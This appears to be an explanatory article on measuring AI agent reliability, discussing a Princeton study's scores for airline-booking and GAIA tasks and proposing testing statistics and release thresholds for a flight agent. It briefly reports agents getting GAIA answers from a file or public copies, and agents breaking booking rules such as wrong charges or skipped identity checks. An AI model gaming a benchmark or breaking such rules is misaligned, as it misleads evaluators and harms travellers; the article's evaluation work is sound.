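Calibration scores improved in recent models, but they depend on accuracy. If an agent always claims 100% confidence, its calibration and predictability scores both equal its accuracy, so they rise as it completes more tasks even though the claim remains useless. Some Gemini models come close to this pattern on the airline tasks. Princeton's *Provider* page for Google lists Gemini 2.5 Flash at 59.0% accuracy and 0.60 calibration, and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash at 80.8% and 0.81. Discrimination stayed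 near the level of guessing, at 0.53 for the older model and 0.52 for the newer one.

Calibration may also differ between kinds of work. Most agents were overconfident on the airline tasks, but *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found underconfidence in five agents, running GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, that reproduced the computations in scientific papers. The agents succeeded in 93% of runs but stated an average confidence of 32.1%. Their confidence was correlated with the number of tool errors they had met, which was unrelated to success, and none of them distinguished successful runs from failed ones better than guessing would. An airline would therefore need to set a confidence threshold using tests on its own bookings.

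### Why safety stays out of the average

The safety score covers rule-breaking, such as charging a wrong amount, skipping an identity check or changing a booking without permission:

safety = 1 − (share of runs with a violation × average severity of those violations)

In the safety score, a low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. An agent that does something disastrous in 1% of runs and behaves perfectly otherwise scores 0.99, and could look excellent if this were averaged with the other scores. The researchers therefore treat safety as a separate hard limit and calculate overall reliability as the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability.

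That solves only part of the problem, because 0.99 also looks reassuring on its own. The weights also span a narrow range. A severe violation counts only four times as much as a minor one, but a non-refundable ticket to the wrong city can cost a hundred times as much as a small overcharge.

### Two years of new models

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose steeply but overall reliability rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Newer models broke fewer rules, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

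The dashboard's pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* show how the scores combine on the airline tasks:

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
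| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Overall reliability, without safety | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku completes a fifth of the tasks and breaks a rule in 64% of runs, yet its overall reliability score is 0.70. It gets the maximum score for handling faults and scores fairly well on consistency, mostly because repeated failure counts as consistent behavior.

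The accuracy figures fit three runs of each task (62 successes in 78 runs for GPT-5.5), not the five the paper describes. If each task was run three times, the consistency scores mean that results varied on seven tasks for Claude 3 Haiku, six for GPT-5.2 and five for GPT-5.5, so outcome consistency improved by one task from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5. Nearly two thirds of the rise in overall reliability comes from predictability, which partly reflects accuracy.

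These details make it harder to say that reliability improved only slightly. Averaged over both tests, the 15 agents range from 0.69 to 0.87 in reliability, a much narrower range than their 16.7% to 80.0% in accuracy. On the airline tasks, reliability rose from 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 0.86 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, released 13 months later, which is a large gain within such a narrow range. Weak progress on individual measures, such as discrimination on GAIA, is better evidence of a problem than the slow rise of the average.

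The dashboard still listed the same 15 agents in late November 2026, with no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or later models.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

Until agents are perfectly accurate, those with equal accuracy can fail in very different ways, so reliability may not improve just because models do. The researchers accept that perfect accuracy would bring reliability, because an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence every time. But they note that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

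The formula for outcome consistency shows that each side is right at different levels of accuracy. Measuring consistency adds a lot of information at an accuracy of 80%, where it can be anywhere from 0.36 to 1, but little at 99%, where it can't fall below 0.96. Nadgir and colleagues, whose agents already scored near the maximum, likewise found that the more accurate agents were more consistent, though they tested only five.

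Even high accuracy doesn't show how serious the remaining failures are. Rabanser and colleagues argue that for high-stakes work without supervision, unpredictable failures stop mattering only at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent handling 10,000 bookings a month would fail 100 times a month at 99% accuracy, ten times a month at 99.9%, and about once every ten months at 99.999%. Ten failures a month would be trivial if they were failed searches, but might matter if the agent bought the wrong non-refundable tickets.

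They also admit that a straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt this will happen because they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before. That is a reasonable guess, but the data they report are not enough to test it.

### Gaps in the study

The researchers acknowledge that testing on two benchmarks, with one scaffold each, is a narrow basis, and that another scaffold could produce a different profile. They also turned off random word choice where they could, which may make agents look more consistent than they would be in production. They used GPT-4o to judge safety violations, although it is older than most of the models tested. A reviewer on PREreview, a preprint review site, adds that equal weights suit few real uses and that correlated metrics may count the same strength twice.

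The dashboard describes another problem that the team found and fixed. Agents could get GAIA's answers from a file in their working directory or from copies on public websites, and some did.

For a booking agent, the study's biggest gap is in the conditions it tests. Of the four ways real bookings depart from the script, it covers only system errors, and only mildly. It has no users who change a request midway, for example.

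### A test plan for the flight agent

An airline or travel agency can keep the study's main idea, separate scores from repeated runs, and replace its conditions with the ones that travellers meet:

1. Collect several hundred requests from real traffic, remove personal details and have two people agree on every acceptable outcome. Keep some requests hidden from the developers. Nadgir and colleagues warn that developers who keep adjusting an agent to a fixed test can raise its score without improving its general ability.
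2. Run each request several times under ordinary conditions, in the traveller's own words and in reworded versions that a person has checked.
3. Run versions with a visible error, a lost reply after payment, an incomplete search without a warning, an ambiguous date, and a change of date before the hold, during it and after payment. Inject each fault where the scaffold's own retries can't hide it, and log whether it reached the agent.
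4. Record more than the final booking: extra purchases, questions asked, rules broken and what the agent told the traveller. For agents that act on outside systems, *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds recoverability and governability. Here that could mean checking that the agent repairs a wrong hold, and that it stops before payment when a person tells it to.
5. Repeat a sample with real people as the travellers, because simulated customers can distort the score.

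*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, advises against averaging stress-test results with ordinary results. An average over equal numbers of each kind of test would apply only to a service in which every kind of trouble is equally common. A company should report the results for each kind of test separately, then use its own traffic to estimate the overall result.

The following example uses the same invented mixture of requests as the first section. It separates failures in which the agent gives up from failures in which it buys the wrong thing:

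| Kind of request | Share | A gives up | A buys wrongly | B gives up | B buys wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 55% | 1% | 1% | 4% | 0.2% |
| System fault or lost connection | 10% | 10% | 4% | 20% | 1% |
| Revised midway | 15% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 1% |
| Ambiguous | 20% | 4% | 8% | 15% | 2% |
| Per 1,000 requests | | 31 | 33 | 93 | 7.6 |

Agent A succeeds on 93.6% of requests and agent B on 89.9%. If giving up costs £5 of staff time and a wrong purchase costs £180, A's failures cost £6.10 per request on average and B's cost £1.83. B is better unless giving up costs more than about £74. The company should recalculate when its traffic changes, because a storm that closes an airport, for example, would produce many more faults and changed plans than a normal week.

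### How many runs are enough

Suppose the agent books 300 different trips without a wrong purchase. If its true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. That chance is 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

So 300 clean runs show, at 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs:

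| Independent runs without a failure | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 78 | 3.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

An agent that buys a wrong ticket once in 200 trips would still pass the 300-run test 22% of the time. The chance of missing rare faults also weakens the Princeton researchers' claim that their metrics could have exposed the weaknesses of Operator and Replit's agent before release, and they didn't test either product. If Operator skipped its confirmation on one purchase in 200, a test with 78 purchases would miss the fault about two times in three.

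Repeated runs of the same few requests are weaker evidence of reliability than runs of different requests, because an agent that can handle a request once will probably handle it again. Suppose an agent always fails on 5% of requests, such as those with an infant on a parent's lap, and always succeeds on the others. A test that runs ten randomly chosen requests 30 times each has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including none of the difficult ones, in which case the agent would complete all 300 runs. With 300 different requests, the chance of including no difficult ones is practically zero.

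Statisticians express this as an effective number of runs:

effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of runs per request and r is the correlation between runs of the same request. If r is 0.5, ten requests run 30 times each give as much information as about 19 independent runs, while 60 requests run five times each give as much as 100. GPT-5.5's 78 airline runs are equivalent to roughly 35 independent runs, so its accuracy of 79.5% has a margin of error of about 14 points. Repeats are still necessary for measuring consistency, but a company that wants to bound the failure rate should spend most of its budget on new requests.

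Comparing two versions of an agent takes fewer runs if both attempt the same requests. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses McNemar's test, which counts the tasks that only one version solves consistently. If an update gains nine tasks and loses three, it may not be an improvement, because two equally reliable versions would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time.

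### Release thresholds

A company should set its minimum acceptable scores before it sees any results, or it may be tempted to adjust the minimums to match what the agent achieved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) calls these minimums "floors" and keeps the metrics separate, so a high completion rate can't compensate for duplicate tickets.

A company can use the cost of wrong purchases to set a limit on how often they happen. If it can afford to lose 50p per booking and a wrong purchase costs £180, the failure rate must stay below 0.28%. Demonstrating that takes about 1,080 independent runs without a wrong purchase. If travellers approve each booking and catch 80% of the mistakes, the agent's error rate can be as high as 1.4%, and about 215 error-free runs are enough. The 80% figure would also need testing. Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that tools whose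 output a person reviews don't need to be as reliable as agents that act alone.

A good agent will often fail a test that allows no errors. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.1% would make at least one wrong purchase in 1,080 runs about two thirds of the time. Allowing one error and still showing that the rate is below 0.28% takes about 1,700 runs.

Fault injection lets a company test rare events with far fewer runs. If 2% of bookings lose their reply, 1,000 ordinary runs would include only about 20 lost replies. If the company deliberately drops 300 replies and finds no duplicate ticket, it can conclude that duplicates follow fewer than 1% of lost replies, and so affect fewer than one booking in 5,000. This holds only if the injected losses resemble real ones, including those where the booking appears in the airline's records after a delay.

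An agent that meets the lower floor could start by preparing bookings for travellers to approve. Their corrections would show where the agent fails on real requests, but the company should also check a sample of approved bookings for mistakes that travellers missed. It could remove the approval step once the agent meets the stricter floor, and should repeat the tests whenever the model, the scaffold or the airline's interface changes.
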